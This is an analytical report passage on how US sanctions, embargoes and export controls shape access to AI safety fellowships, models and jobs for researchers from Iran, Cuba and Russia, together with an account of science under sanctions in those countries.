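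US law appears to restrict access to frontier models less for Russia and China than for Iran and Cuba. Export-control specialists told the Miami Herald in June 2026 that the export regulations do not control remote access, which is how most people use these models. Russia and China are also under no comprehensive embargo, so their exclusion looks largely like company policy. The embargoes on Iran and Cuba do cover services, so a company would need a permission that applies. In 2022 the Treasury widened one such permission for Iran, General License D-2, to support internet freedom. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, welcomed the change as a step that would let other companies serve Iranians. It is less clear whether the licence covers access to a frontier model.

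GitHub obtained a Treasury licence and has been fully available in Iran since 2021. Its hosted service is also generally open to developers in Cuba, and it treats the Russian-occupied territories of Ukraine as sanctioned, but not Russia itself. It flags accounts by location and payment history and says it does not use nationality. Its payment processors may still refuse Iranian customers, and its coding assistant, Copilot, is unavailable in Cuba, Iran and Russia without US authorisation. GitLab, a competitor, restricts its paid software in the same way. GitLab's *Trade Compliance* calls Russia an embargoed country, which overstates US sanctions law, but notes that its free Community Edition is publicly available and not subject to the export regulations. GitHub's licence is strong evidence that a company can reopen a service if it is willing to spend time negotiating with the Treasury, but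 an AI company that would gain a few dozen safety researchers has less reason to do so than a code platform with many Iranian users.

Programmes that give researchers free or subsidised access to AI models have the same geographic restrictions. Anthropic gives credits for scientific work with its models, but its August 2026 rules exclude legal residents of Cuba, Iran, Russia, China and several other countries. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program Application* offered subsidised access for work on AI risks and particularly encouraged people with little money or institutional support to apply, but only in countries where OpenAI supports its API.

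Fellowships often include a budget for computing power. MATS gave each fellow in its autumn 2026 programme $8,000 a month for computing, and the Anthropic and Astra fellowships each provide about $15,000 a month, some of which can go on other research costs. An applicant who cannot take up a place loses this budget along with the stipend and the mentor. Renting comparable computing power privately would be expensive anywhere, and it became harder in Russia in March 2022, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers, although no law at the time required them to turn away every Russian customer. Open-weight models are the main lawful alternative. Small ones run on an ordinary computer, but the largest need the kind of chips that US export controls restrict.

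### A cancelled grant

In the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Russian machine-learning researcher wrote online that a funder had cancelled his AI safety grant and asked him to return the rest of the money. A colleague attributed the cancellation to sanctions. On 15 March the researcher added that he apparently would not have to return the money, but was still looking for a job. One commenter thought the funder was being far too cautious. Another thought the law had left it no choice and expected a different donor to step in.

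This is one person's account, and it does not establish whether the law required the cancellation. US sanctions did not forbid grants to Russians in general. But on the day of the invasion the Treasury blocked VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, so paying someone who was not on any sanctions list could still be illegal because of their bank. That might explain why a funder stopped paying, but it does not explain well why the funder asked for money back. The funder apparently changed its mind within weeks, which suggests that this request, at least, came from caution or confusion.

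Grants to individuals often pay for a few months of full-time work, so a delayed payment that a university department could absorb can leave an independent researcher without income and push them into another field. Small funders are also less able than large ones to get legal advice when sanctions rules change suddenly.

### Getting and keeping a job

Full-time jobs at AI companies are more open to foreigners than many fellowships. Anthropic sponsors visas for staff, though not for every role or candidate, so someone in Moscow could be ineligible for its fellowship but eligible for a staff job. An Iranian candidate outside the United States still faces the entry ban, even if an employer offers to sponsor a visa.

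Foreign researchers already in the United States are subject to deemed-export rules, which matter most when their work involves unreleased models. In June 2026 these rules briefly affected all of Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own employees in the United States, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied equally to British and Iranian employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign employees too. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June.

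Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that deemed-export rules could still restrict work on future models and particular kinds of work. Evaluators who test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons may receive controlled information in its answers. If the evaluator is a foreign national, the company may need a licence for that person and, if so, must keep them away from the controlled work until the government decides. Licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The rules for military technology are stricter still, so according to the article, companies would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related evaluations, though not from using the models altogether. Testing for dangerous capabilities is central to safety work, so the deemed-export rules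 could restrict safety staff more than many other employees.

The article recommends vetting people according to how sensitive their access is, and judging them more by their contacts and conduct than by their nationality. It estimates that most employees would need only basic checks. This system would be much better for an Iranian or Russian researcher than a general ban, but companies could still find it simpler to hire someone else.

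### Applicants in Tehran, Moscow and Havana

Suppose three equally qualified people apply to MATS from Tehran, Moscow and Havana, hoping for a job in AI safety afterwards. Each has one citizenship, no US visa and no tie to a listed institution.

| Step | Tehran | Moscow | Havana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship in Berkeley | Closed by the US entry ban | Open with a J-1 visa | Closed by the suspension of J visas |
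| US stipend paid at home | Illegal without a licence | Generally lawful, but CAIS refuses | Possibly lawful, but CAIS refuses |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | Closed by the companies; the embargo may also forbid access | Closed by the companies | Closed by the companies; the embargo may also forbid access |
| GitHub's hosted service | Open under a Treasury licence | Open | Open |
| Skilled job in the United States | Closed by the US entry ban | Open with a work visa | Open in principle, on a short visa |

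An applicant in Tehran cannot take up a paid MATS place in Berkeley, and the embargo prevents MATS from moving the place online. They could go to London only if they arranged a British visa on their own. At home, they can study published work, use GitHub, run open-weight models and submit papers to American journals. Universities and employers in countries without an embargo on Iran can also offer them a place, although American funding might bring the project under US rules.

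The Moscow applicant has the best chance of reaching Berkeley. They would have to go abroad for a visa interview, but the fellowship is otherwise open to them on the same terms as to other foreigners. If the visa is refused, participating remotely would not in itself break US law, but MATS and the mentor would have to agree, a bank would have to process the stipend, and the research could not depend on models that their owners do not offer in Russia.

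For someone in Havana, the most promising routes into AI safety work are a fellowship outside the United States or a remote place at MATS. The remote place depends on whether MATS concludes that the Treasury's permission for grants covers the stipend. An American employer could sponsor an H-1B visa, but few will do that for a newcomer who has had no chance to build a record in the field.

A Canadian work permit would help all three a great deal. They would meet the location rule for Anthropic's fellowship, and could receive a CAIS stipend and use the main commercial models. The Iranian and the Cuban would still face US travel restrictions until they could travel on a Canadian passport, which takes years to get. The current rules therefore give researchers from Iran and Cuba a strong reason to emigrate, but steer them away from Berkeley, where several of the main training programmes are based.

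## What have decades of sanctions done to science in Iran and Cuba?

The United States has kept a comprehensive embargo on Iran for 31 years and on Cuba for more than 60. Despite the embargo, Iranian scientists publish many papers and write many with Americans. Roohi (2026), in *Iran’s great scientific divergence*, counts 877 Iranian articles and reviews in 1996, the year after the embargo began, and 76,939 in 2024.

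### Growth under the embargo

Iranian science had its steepest fall earlier, from about 500 papers in 1978, more than South Korea published, to about 122 in 1984. In between, Iran had a revolution, went to war with Iraq and closed every university from 1980 to 1983. The number of university teachers dropped from 16,877 to 9,042. The United States also imposed its first sanctions in 1979, but closing the universities would have stopped most research even without them. Akhondzadeh (2017), in *Research in Iran*, blames the war above all, and reports that Iran published twice as many indexed articles as Turkey before the revolution and a tenth as many after the war.

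Roohi also estimates what Iran might have published without the break of 1979. One method, synthetic control, combines data from other countries into an artificial Iran that resembles the real one before the break. After the break, the real Iran's output falls far below the artificial one's. However, China makes up 80% of the mixture, and the gap shrinks substantially when Roohi leaves China out. Another method applies South Korea's growth rates to Iran's 1978 output and gives about 245,000 papers in 2024, but using Taiwan or Turkey instead implies a much smaller loss. All of these estimates count losses from 1979 onward, so they combine the effects of the revolution, the war, domestic policy and sanctions.

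Iran's citation impact has grown more slowly than its output of papers. Field-weighted citation impact compares a country's papers with the world average for the same field and year, which is 1. Iran's score rose from 0.53 in 1996 to 1.12 in 2024. Its average for 2015–2024 was 1.03, which is ordinary rather than poor, though a little below South Korea (1.11) and Taiwan (1.13) and far below Singapore (1.89). Roohi argues that Iran's influence has not kept pace with its output, because output grew 88-fold while citation impact only doubled. That comparison is too harsh, since no country's average could grow 88-fold relative to the world's. Roohi suggests that Iran's citation impact is held back by promotion rules that reward the number of papers and by limited contact with leading groups abroad, but does not separate their effects.

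### Why did co-authorship rise?

The share of Iranian papers with a foreign co-author fell from 1996 to 2004, which some analysts treat as a period of lighter sanctions. It rose from 2010 to 2015, as the UN, the United States and the EU tightened sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. This is surprising because papers with foreign co-authors often depend on visas, money and willing partners, so sanctions should affect them more than total output.

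One explanation is that hardship pushes scientists to look abroad for money, equipment and patients. International co-authorship also rose in Iraq after the 2003 war, and in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. But if hardship were the main cause in Iran, co-authorship should have risen when GDP fell. The correlation between Iran's GDP and its international co-authorship is slightly positive and not statistically significant (r = 0.183, p = 0.417). GDP is a poor proxy for sanctions, because oil prices and government policy affect it too. The result doesn't support the hardship explanation, but the test is too weak to rule it out.

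The earlier fall in the share of Iranian papers with foreign co-authors has a simpler explanation, which is that Iranian universities expanded and produced far more purely domestic work. In 1996 Iran published fewer than 900 papers, and a larger share of them had foreign co-authors than in China, Germany, Japan, Britain or the United States. By 2017 Iran had the lowest share of the six countries, but a falling share of a rapidly growing total can still mean many more joint papers. The comprehensive US embargo also dates from 1995, so 1996 is an odd year to start a period of lighter sanctions.

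*Evolution of Iran’s health research system over the past 50 years* reports that between 2005 and 2014 Iran's international collaboration grew about as fast as Egypt's and Israel's and faster than Turkey's. Collaboration clearly did not collapse, but sanctions may still have slowed its growth, since Iran might otherwise have outpaced all three countries.

The number of Iranian papers and their visibility did move apart. Iran climbed in world and regional rankings by number of papers without a matching gain in rankings by visibility, and a test for steady trends makes chance an unlikely explanation (Mann–Kendall, p < 0.0002). Several things probably contributed:

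- Databases such as PubMed, the main index of medical research, covered almost no Iranian journals in the two decades after the revolution and then added many. This raises the count even if nobody writes an extra paper.
- Iranian universities made promotion depend on publishing in indexed journals, which encourages researchers to write more papers and to divide their results among them.
- Some foreign journals refused Iranian manuscripts, so their authors turned to newer and less widely read ones.

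Only the last of these is a direct effect of sanctions, and there is good testimony for it. *Pressures and constraints on Iranian research*, by Saberi, a physicist at the University of Tehran, describes journals that cited sanctions when rejecting papers from Iran in 2013. In *Control of antimicrobial resistance in Iran*, a manager at the Iranian Mycological Society says that most journals reject a paper immediately on seeing the authors' affiliation. Publishing with Iranian academics had been lawful under a Treasury licence since 2004, so many of these refusals look like over-compliance. But a paper that one journal refuses often appears in another, so refusals affect who reads a paper more than whether it is published. Saberi also notes that Iranian physicists published more than 12,000 of their 29,000 papers between 2011 and 2013, when sanctions were tightening.

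*Analysis of the Impact of Economic Sanctions on Health Research* concludes that Iranian scientists published significantly less after the sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, but its evidence is weak. Two of its graphs count papers that match phrases such as "sanctions of Iranian scientists", which measures interest in the subject rather than how much Iranian scientists published. Another graph draws a falling trend line through Iranian papers in PubMed, but the line explains only about 5% of the variation (R² = 0.048). Roohi's counts, which cover all fields, show rapid growth until the early 2020s, when output levelled off.

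### American co-authors

Americans are the most frequent foreign co-authors of researchers in Iran. The Hoover Institution's *Iran’s S&T Ecosystem* (2025), a guide for US research-security staff written with Texas A&M University, counts 2,051 joint papers in 2015 and 5,153 in 2024. The number grew even though the United States left the nuclear deal and restored its sanctions in 2018. It dipped in 2021, but so did other countries' collaboration with Iran, perhaps because of the pandemic.

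Iranians write more papers with Americans than with Russians, even though the United States has an embargo on Iran and Russia does not. Iran's government has tried for years to build closer ties with Russia, but Russia has never ranked above 19th among Iran's research partners. China rose from fifth place to second, behind the United States, between 2019 and 2021. Britain, Canada and Australia complete the top five.

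Emigration explains this ranking better than the law does. *50 years of Iranian clinical, biomedical, and public health research* notes that the United States, Britain and Canada are among the most common destinations for Iranians who study or settle abroad. Those who stay may keep working with colleagues at home, and those who return may keep writing with their former supervisors. When a professor moves from Tehran to Michigan and keeps publishing with the same students, papers that would have been domestic become international. A rise in international co-authorship can therefore be a sign of brain drain, so it is not good evidence that sanctions do little harm.

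Even being on the SDN list does not always end collaboration. In 2012, the US government listed a computer engineering professor at Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading technical university, over human-rights abuses. The professor co-wrote a 2018 paper on encryption with a scholar in the United States, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and the two published together again as late as 2023. Hoover presents such cases as a security problem. They also show that a ban can have little effect on co-authorship when nobody checks the list.

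### What the nuclear deal changed

Iran had a brief respite from many sanctions between January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect, and May 2018, when the United States withdrew. In Physics Today's *Iranian scientists persevere under renewed sanctions* (2019), scientists in Iran said that neither the deal nor its end had changed their work much. But suppliers of laboratory equipment reopened offices in Iran, and the University of Isfahan bought nanoscience instruments that became hard to repair or replace after 2018. As many as 200 foreign delegations came to discuss collaboration, though only a few new projects resulted.

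This is weak evidence that sanctions matter little, because the thaw lasted less than two and a half years and left many restrictions in place. Few laboratories can find a foreign partner, win a grant, complete a study and publish it in that time. Foreign companies and universities also had reason to think the sanctions might return.

Moving money is a more persistent problem. Mount Sinai's medical school in New York had a US government grant to study heart disease with researchers in Tehran, but could not transfer the Iranian share. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, planned to reduce health inequalities in six cities including Tehran, but the plan failed for the same reason. The BMJ's publishing arm waived its open-access fees for authors in Iran because banks would not process the payments. *Science under Sanctions* (Dezhina, 2023) describes scientists who pay conference fees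 with bank cards from other countries or ask emigrant colleagues to pay. They also buy basic laboratory equipment from China and use unlicensed copies of software, but such workarounds are poorly suited to obtaining thousands of advanced chips.

Iranian scientists told Physics Today that the fall of the rial hurt them more than the sanctions themselves. The currency lost over two-thirds of its value in 2018, and one physicist's relatively good salary shrank to the equivalent of about $400 a month. Many scientists could no longer afford foreign conferences, and students struggled to pay for the tests that American graduate schools require.

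The two causes overlap, because restrictions on oil sales and banking helped weaken the rial. *Does The Trillion-Dollar Cost of Sanctions Matter for Iranian Economic Development?* (2024) uses synthetic control to estimate that sanctions cost Iran about $1.2 trillion between 2011 and 2022. The government still chose how to spend the money it had. It planned to raise research spending to 3% of GDP by 2015, but Dezhina reports that it stayed between 0.79% and 0.83% from 2012 to 2020. A legal exemption for scientific publishing or conferences cannot make up for a poor economy or a small research budget.

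### Who leaves Iran, and who returns?

Dezhina estimates that about 110,000 scientists of Iranian origin work abroad, nearly as many as the 119,000 scientists in Iran. The figure for those abroad is based on origin, so it may include people who left as children, and it doesn't show how many left because of sanctions.

The best data on return come from *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), a report by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency. It estimates how many foreigners with American doctorates in science and engineering still lived in the United States in February 2023.

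| Citizenship at graduation | Still in the US after about 5 years | Still in the US after about 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 97% | 96% |
| India | 86% | 75% |
| China | 83% | 85% |
| Turkey | 53% | 50% |
| South Korea | 50% | 45% |
| All countries | 73% | 68% |

Almost no Iranians in this group had left the United States. The share who had left was more than 40 percentage points higher for people from Turkey, a neighbour of similar size without an embargo. Sanctions plausibly explain part of the difference, because they reduce the pay, equipment and foreign contacts that a returning scientist can expect. But Iran also has political repression, compulsory military service for men and few jobs for graduates. Leaving the United States is risky too, since many Iranian students had single-entry visas and there is no US embassy in Iran to issue new ones. The figures leave out anyone who studied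 in Canada, Europe or Iran.

Reza Mansouri, a physicist at Sharif University and former deputy research minister, told Physics Today that, by his rough estimate, 80% of Sharif's bachelor's students left Iran and fewer than 10% of those had returned a decade later. Another Sharif physicist, Mohammad Reza Ejtehadi, noticed more scientists coming back after the nuclear deal. His observation is the best hint that easing sanctions can attract people home, but it is one person's impression of a very short period.

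Tighter restrictions do not necessarily send more Iranians to the United States. According to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*, the number of Iranians on temporary visas who earned US doctorates fell from 963 in 2020 to 500 in 2024. The total for all countries rose slightly meanwhile, so the pandemic alone cannot explain the Iranian decline. A doctorate often takes five or six years, so many of the missing graduates would have started between 2017 and 2019. In those years the rial collapsed and the United States introduced its first travel ban, which exempted students but made travel harder for them and their relatives. Physics Today reported at the time that Iranian students were increasingly choosing other countries or staying at home. The share of new Iranian graduates who planned to remain in the United States hardly changed, at 92% in 2020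 and 91% in 2024.

The same probably holds for AI. About three-quarters of all foreign graduates in computing and mathematics stay in the United States for at least ten years, a higher proportion than in science and engineering overall. Any Iranian AI specialists who take up safety research are therefore more likely to do it in Toronto or San Francisco than in Tehran.

### AI research in Iran

Iran has a substantial AI research community. Before the war of 2026, the computing centre at Sharif University alone served more than 3,000 researchers in AI and computer science, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. Iran's government named AI a priority in its 2021 strategy for defence and security science. But no Iranian organisation is yet on McAleese's list of AI safety groups.

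AI is not a prominent subject of the papers that Iranian and American researchers write together. In Hoover's ranking of the 100 most common subjects of joint papers from 2015 to 2024, coronavirus research comes first with 606 papers and electricity grids second with 429. Deep visual recognition, the most obvious AI subject on the list, has 98. The categories are narrow, so AI papers are probably scattered among several of them, including some on energy and medicine. But most of the co-authorship that survived sanctions is in medicine, engineering and materials science. This co-authorship is weak evidence that Iranian and American AI safety researchers could work together as easily, because their field is newer and has few established ties between supervisors and their former students.

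In Roohi's comparison of citation impact, Iran also trails the Netherlands and Singapore in computer science. Part of the gap may come from the way AI researchers publish. The most influential papers appear at a few large conferences, mostly abroad, where attending can matter as much as being accepted. A researcher who cannot travel may get a paper into the proceedings but miss the workshops, conversations and job offers that come with attending. This is less of a problem in medicine, where researchers can publish in leading journals without travelling.

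### War and repression in 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, war has harmed Iranian scientists in ways that have little to do with trade law. Israel attacked Iran that month, and Iran's authorities cut off the international internet for about a week during the twelve-day war. Times Higher Education's *Israel’s strikes have sent shockwaves through Iran’s academic community* names a master's student in computer engineering at Sharif among those killed. The United States and Israel began a much longer campaign on 28 February 2026. By 10 April the Iranian Red Crescent had counted at least 32 damaged universities. A strike on 6 April severely damaged Sharif's computing centre and probably did more immediate harm to Iranian AI research than any single sanctions rule.

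Most damage estimates come from Iranian officials. The science ministry counts 44 damaged scientific and higher-education centres and about $1.9 billion in material losses, according to *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) by Press TV, the state broadcaster. Times Higher Education's *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* describes graduate students locked out of laboratories, internet blackouts and the killing of scientists, some with alleged ties to defence programmes. Universities moved much of their teaching online.

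The Iranian state has also punished its own students. Security forces killed thousands of people while suppressing nationwide protests in January, and in the summer universities began disciplinary hearings for students who had joined campus demonstrations. Times Higher Education's *Iranian universities ‘becoming security battlegrounds’* (2026) reported in July that universities had suspended and expelled scores of students without due process. According to Ynet's *Iran turns universities into a new front in crackdown on dissent* (2026), an Iranian newspaper counted at least ten expulsions each at the University of Tehran and Amir Kabir University. Reporters could not confirm those cases, and the national total is unknown. Some students also lost their jobs. Graduate students who face expulsion for protesting have a strong reason to emigrate regardless of US sanctions.

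Sanctions tightened during the same period. The measures that the 2015 deal had lifted returned in late 2025, and the US Treasury suspended its permissions for academic exchanges and conferences in August 2026. Jafarbeklou (2026), in *The Right to Science Under Siege*, attributes a "digital siege" of Iranian academics to the return of sanctions, although the US licence for internet services remained in force. Any foreign platform that withdrew services allowed by the licence was over-complying. But a researcher in Tehran who cannot open a website may not be able to tell whether the company blocked Iran or the Iranian government cut the connection.

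War and sanctions also make each other worse. In *Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research* (2026), the Iranian scientist Kaveh Madani explains that sanctions make destroyed equipment very expensive and sometimes impossible to replace. If a computing cluster is bombed, export controls may determine whether it is out of use for months or years. UNESCO warns in the same article that if more scientists emigrate, the research workforce may be harder to restore than the buildings. A conservationist in Iran told Mongabay (2026) that the war had made conservationists' isolation "more visible, but it did not create it".

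Iranian output seems likely to drop in 2026 or 2027, but attributing the whole drop to sanctions would be a serious mistake. Data up to 2024 are safer for measuring the effect of sanctions because they end before the strikes.

### Cuba's opening and closing

US policy towards Cuba has changed direction more sharply than policy towards Iran, so Cuba offers a rough test of how science responds when restrictions loosen and tighten. In December 2014 Presidents Barack Obama and Raúl Castro announced that they would restore diplomatic relations. The Treasury widened its permission for professional research and meetings in Cuba in January 2015, and in October 2016 it gave general permission for joint medical research. The embargo remained, because only Congress can repeal it. The Trump administration tightened the rules again from 2017. In 2020 the Treasury withdrew its general permission to attend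 or organise professional meetings in Cuba. It restored that permission in 2022 under President Biden.

If these rules were holding back collaboration, joint papers by Americans and Cubans should have increased after 2014 and fallen after 2017. But counting them by year of publication would be misleading, because a project that two laboratories began in 2015, during the opening, might not be published until 2018, after the closing had begun. Cuba also publishes only a few thousand indexed papers a year, so one large consortium can distort the total. For example, a nuclear research centre in Havana belongs to ALICE, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN that also has many American members. Every ALICE paper counts as US–Cuban co-authorship, even if the Cubans and Americans on it have never spoken.

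A better test would leave out such consortia, allow two or three years for publication, and compare the number of papers Cubans wrote with Americans to the number they wrote with Spaniards and Mexicans, whose countries' laws did not change. Even this test would not isolate the effect of sanctions. The United States also withdrew most of its embassy staff from Havana in September 2017, after diplomats reported unexplained illnesses, and Cubans then had to travel to a third country to apply for most visas. A later fall in joint papers could reflect the difficulty of getting visas as much as Treasury rules.

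### The lung-cancer vaccine

The collaboration between Havana's Center of Molecular Immunology and Roswell Park, a cancer centre in Buffalo, New York, shows what a licence can achieve. The Cuban centre developed CIMAvax-EGF, a vaccine for people who already have lung cancer. It prompts the immune system to make antibodies that reduce the amount of epidermal growth factor in the blood. This protein helps some tumours grow, so reducing it may slow them.

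The two institutions signed an agreement in April 2015, when New York's governor led a trade mission to Havana. They needed permission from the Treasury because of the embargo, and from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the vaccine on American patients. The FDA authorised a trial in October 2016, and Roswell Park began giving patients the vaccine with an existing immunotherapy drug. In 2018 the partners set up a joint company in Cuba, although relations between the two governments had worsened.

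The Treasury had licensed similar work before the opening. In 2004, during a period of strict enforcement, it let the Californian company CancerVax develop three Cuban cancer drugs, including an earlier form of the same vaccine. One condition was that the company pay Cuba in goods such as food and medicine during development. Political goodwill probably helped Roswell Park, but a determined American partner with a valuable product could obtain a licence without it.

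Few AI safety projects have these advantages. A cancer vaccine offers a clear benefit to American patients, and a large hospital can afford lawyers and wait for an answer. A researcher in Havana who wants to test language models has no comparable product to offer, and the American partner might be a small non-profit whose licence application would cost more than the project. Roswell Park's experience is evidence that the embargo can allow serious scientific cooperation, but not that the licensing system works for small or speculative research.

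### Emigration from Cuba

Cuba has lost people much faster than Iran in recent years. Its statistics office counted 11.1 million residents at the end of 2021 and about 9.75 million at the end of 2024, and emigration accounts for most of the fall. US border authorities recorded more than 600,000 encounters with Cubans between October 2021 and September 2024, counting people each time they were stopped. These figures do not show how many emigrants were scientists, but doctors are a rough guide because the state trains and employs both in the same way. Cuba had about 106,000 doctors and lost about 12,000 of them in 2022, including some who retired or took better-paid work outside medicine.

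The embargo alone can't explain the timing, since it was almost 60 years old when the exodus began. The first Trump administration tightened sanctions between 2017 and 2021, with new limits on travel and remittances. But the pandemic also stopped tourism, GDP fell by about 11% in 2020, and a badly timed currency reform in 2021 caused high inflation. The government imprisoned hundreds of people after protests in July 2021. Then, in November 2021, Nicaragua stopped requiring visas from Cubans, which opened a land route to the US border. The visa change fits the start of the surge most closely, though it explains how people left better than why they wanted to.

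State control has affected scientists in particular. Nearly all Cuban researchers work for the government, which sets their pay, and inflation has left many state salaries worth only a few tens of dollars a month at the street exchange rate. Until January 2013, Cubans needed an exit permit to travel abroad. The government can still refuse a passport to professionals whose work it considers vital, and in December 2015 it brought back travel permission for many medical specialists. That was a year into the opening, when Washington was making exchanges easier, so a study of American policy alone would miss Havana's renewed limits on doctors' travel.

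### Comparing the two countries

Scientists in Iran and Cuba have trouble with payments, equipment and visas, and both governments control universities closely. Sanctions also weaken the economies that pay for research. Some collaboration has continued because of personal contacts, such as those between an emigrant and former colleagues in Tehran, or between staff at two cancer centres who had come to trust each other.

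The two countries differ greatly, however. Iran has about nine times Cuba's population, 440 civilian universities and, for most of this period, much higher oil revenue, so it could expand its research system while under sanctions. Cuba concentrated its limited resources in a few fields, above all biotechnology, and could not build as broad a system. Many Iranian scientists came to the United States as doctoral students and stayed in research, which kept them in touch with laboratories at home. Cuban scientists had another route, because a 1966 US law, as later amended, lets most Cubans who were lawfully admitted apply for permanent residence after a year, whatever their profession. They could therefore settle without a university place or a research job, but might also be more likely to leave science. Iran's experience is a better guide to countries with many technical graduates. Cuba's is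 more relevant where a single institute may contain most of the national expertise in a subject, as would probably be the case for AI safety in a small country.

No one can observe how science in Iran or Cuba would have developed without sanctions. Few scientists working in Cuba today can remember a time before the embargo, and Iran's first sanctions came in the year of its revolution. Later policy changes were short-lived and coincided with new visa rules, economic crises or repression. Comparing Iran with Turkey or Egypt helps, but those countries also differ from it in their politics, oil income and freedom to travel.

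Comparing institutions within Iran would remove some of these differences. Hoover identifies 20 Iranian universities and research institutions with military or security ties, only three of which are named on US sanctions lists. If joint papers with Americans fell at those three after they were listed but not at the other 17, that would be fairly good evidence that listing reduced collaboration. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the US government does not choose its targets at random and some of the unlisted institutions belong to ministries or forces that are themselves listed. It would also measure only the added effect of being listed, since the embargo already covers all 20.

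## What happened to Russian science after 2022?

Russian scientists lost most of their formal ties to Western institutions within months of the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Until then, Russian universities had taken part in European funding programmes and large Western experiments, so the break is easier to date than any in Iran or Cuba. It is not much easier to explain, because sanctions, boycotts, arrests and the mobilisation of reservists all came within the same seven months. Each gave Russian scientists a reason to leave or foreign colleagues a reason to avoid working with them.

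### The break with the West

The United States tightened its export controls on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). In March the European Commission stopped signing research contracts with Russian organisations and froze payments under existing grants. In April the EU banned support for Russian state-owned bodies, which removed them from projects already under way. Olga Orlova, a Russian science journalist who heads T-invariant, an independent news site for academics, counts 86 such projects at the start of 2022 (*Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, 2026).

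In June the White House told federal agencies to wind down research with Russian government institutions and start no new projects. Orlova calls this a "general institutional ban", which is too strong. Projects begun before the invasion could finish, and the guidance applied only to the US government and its affiliated organisations. A private American university could still work with a Russian one that was not on a sanctions or export-control list.

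Funders and universities themselves imposed some of the strictest limits, which applied whether or not a scientist's university was on a sanctions list. In the first month of the war, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council ruled out spending its grants on scientists with a Russian affiliation. In T-invariant's *How Russian mathematics lost to the war*, a mathematician in Britain describes a grant that stayed frozen until a Japanese mathematician replaced a planned visitor from Moscow's Higher School of Economics. Two British mathematics centres could not let Russian colleagues give talks, even by video.

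Suppliers of journals and databases withdrew in the same months. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, announced on 11 March that it would end all business in Russia and disconnected Russian institutions in May. On 31 March about 15 large publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, suspended sales to research organisations in Russia and Belarus. Elsevier then cut off access to its index, Scopus. These look mainly like company decisions, because Russia was under no comprehensive embargo.

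The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that Russia had lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based scientific output. Most new AI papers are free to read, so the loss probably hurt chemists and doctors more than machine-learning researchers. Russians could still publish abroad, because most journals refused calls to reject Russian manuscripts, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues point out in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?* (2024). In March 2026 Pleiades Publishing, which produces English versions of the academy's journals with Springer Nature, announced that the partnership would end during the year. If those journals drop out of international indexes, Russian output will appear to fall again even if the amount of research doesn't.

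The particle physics laboratory CERN took much longer to act. Its council declared in June 2022 that it intended to let its agreements with Russia expire in 2024, confirmed this in December 2023, and completed the exit in November 2024. Orlova slightly overstates the break in writing that CERN ended "all cooperation with Russia", because CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow. Joint papers fell well before the formal exit, so a study that dated the break to November 2024 would miss most of the decline. Russia had ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries that published most with CERN, but by 2023 it was 16th.

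### Skoltech and MIPT

Two of the universities sanctioned by the United States are important in AI. Skoltech, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, opened in 2011 in partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIPT, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, is one of Russia's leading technical universities. Orlova writes that the US Treasury sanctioned both in August 2022, making any cooperation with them illegal for Americans. Official documents support the date for Skoltech, but they show that MIPT was listed earlier and that the ban was narrower than Orlova describes.

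The US Department of Commerce had already added MIPT to its Military End-User List in November 2021, three months before the invasion. That list, which is separate from the Entity List, requires a licence to send certain items to organisations with military ties. The August round began with the US Department of State's *Imposing Additional Costs on Russia for Its Continued War Against Ukraine* (2022). *US introduces sanctions against 24 Russian technology companies*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced 24 targets, including research institutes with defence links. An article on the legal publishing platform Conventus Law names MIPT and Skoltech among them. TASS's *US Treasury blacklists Skolkovo Foundation* (2022) reports that Americans had until 1 September to wind up their dealings with Skoltech. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*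 still showed Skoltech on the SDN list in September 2026.

Both universities face other restrictions. The Free Russia Foundation's *Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology* reports that under US export rules, Skoltech needs a licence for every item, and the stated policy is to deny it. MIPT is on the Pentagon's research-security list, the *FY22 Section 1286 List* (2024). In October 2022 the Commerce Department also added several research institutes to the Entity List, including the Kurchatov Institute and the Lebedev Institute of Physics, according to the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official gazette.

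The August designations carry the usual SDN restrictions, according to a US Department of State notice. These cover teaching, consulting and paid work, but the exemption for informational materials probably still lets an American journal review and print a Skoltech paper. Orlova counts 55 Russian research organisations on at least one Western sanctions list by April 2026, and says that being listed prohibits publishing with their authors. No such prohibition exists for an institute that is only on the Entity List.

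The SDN listing had an unusually direct effect on Skoltech's staff. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The great Russian brain drain* (2023), 35 professors with US passports resigned, and the rector said they all left at once in August 2022. Americans need a licence to work for an SDN-listed employer. Professors leaving in protest or fear would probably have gone in March, so the law best explains the timing. The listing was not the only cause of Skoltech's isolation, since MIT had ended its partnership with Skoltech soon after the invasion.

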